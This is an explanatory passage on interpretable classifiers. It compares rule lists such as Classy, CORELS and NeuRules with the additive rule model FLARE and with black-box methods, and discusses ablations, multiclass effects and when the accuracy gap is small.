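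Using only the 20 largest contributions to each FLARE prediction caused a small loss. Using only the ten largest lowered macro-F1 by about one point overall, with a drop of 2.4 points on multiclass data and 0.3 on binary data. Using only the five rules that fit best lowered it by 3.2 points. A rule list is the extreme case because it uses one rule per decision. Its loss might be smaller than this trend suggests, because its rules are meant to decide alone, while most FLARE rules contain one test and are meant to work together.

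When the researchers limited each FLARE rule to scoring one class, macro-F1 fell by 5 to 28 points on the data sets with several classes but hardly changed on the only two-class data set. With two classes, taking points from one has the same effect as giving them to the other, but with several, a rule can be valuable because it rules out one class and leaves the others open, which a rule with only one class cannot express. The researchers tried only four data sets, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

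This last restriction applies to RIPPER and CORELS, whose rules each predict one class. Classy's rules can leave several classes possible, as the first rule of the zoo list does with invertebrates and bugs. But once that rule captures an animal, no later rule can determine which of the two it is, whereas another rule could in an additive model.

The full version of FLARE averages eight models, each trained on a different split of the data. Averaging added 2.4 points, more than any other component. The average of eight additive models is a longer additive model, but the average of eight rule lists is not a rule list. A list learner therefore has to give up this gain, as Letham and colleagues did when they reported a single rule list for stroke.

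A FLARE model with 100 rules of one test each scored 73.6. Adding 20 rules with up to two tests each raised the score by 0.4 points, which is not statistically significant. Much of the signal in these data sets apparently consists of separate effects of single features, which a rule list expresses poorly. For example, if a machine breaks down when at least three of five warning signs are present, a point score needs five rules, one for each sign. A set of "yes" rules needs ten, one for every combination of three signs, each with three tests.

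Readers must follow more rules when a model adds them up. The full FLARE model keeps about 270 different rules on average. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez say they did not measure how well people understand the rules or how stable the rules are across random seeds. The benchmark therefore measures how much accuracy a list loses, but not how much having one rule per decision helps readers.

### Which data sets show a small gap

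The clearest ties between rule lists and black-box models are on outcomes that nobody can predict well. All seven list programs in the study by Xu and colleagues scored between 0.65 and 0.67 on the COMPAS records, and lists also roughly matched random forests on the stroke and hospital data. Classy was far behind a support vector machine on chess endgames, whose outcomes follow from the rules of the game. Noughts and crosses has no noise either, but Classy made few errors there because eight short patterns describe every win. A large gap needs both a predictable outcome and a pattern that short rules can't describe.

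The experiments with FLARE suggest that letting few rules decide lowers accuracy more when there are many classes. The most extreme case in the benchmark paper uses photographs of birds. A neural network first turns each photograph into 112 described traits, and a second model then picks one of 200 species. When the second model learned from human descriptions of the traits, logistic regression scored 45.5 in macro-F1, NeuRules 19.3 and RL-Net 3.3. On skin images with 12 traits and five groups of diagnoses, the same three scored 39.5, 33.9 and 34.0. But the gap can be small even with many classes. Classy nearly matched a support vector machine on the ten LED digits.

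The study by Xu and colleagues has four data sets with only numeric features. NeuRules, which learns its cut points, averages 0.81 on them, and Classy averages 0.72. Most of the difference comes from one data set, Ring. Classy is slightly ahead of NeuRules on all three data sets without numeric features. Coarse cuts are a limit of the learning program, so finer or learned cuts can shrink the part of a gap that coarse cuts cause.

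Simple models do relatively well on small data sets because complex models need more cases to learn finer patterns. On the two collections together, logistic regression has an average rank of 5.7 among the 20 methods for data sets with up to 1,000 training cases and worse than 8.8 for larger ones. Differences between methods are also harder to see on small data sets. With 100 test cases and an accuracy near 70%, chance alone moves the result by about 4.6 points, which could hide a real gap of three points. The benchmark shows no sign that lists catch up on small data, since FLARE stays clearly ahead of the other rule learners at every size.

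None of these features predicts the accuracy gap reliably enough to replace a direct comparison. Rudin proposes that organisations that introduce a black box should have to report the accuracy of interpretable models too. The CC18 results suggest that such a report should include an additive model and a tree, because a rule list alone would often overstate how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model.
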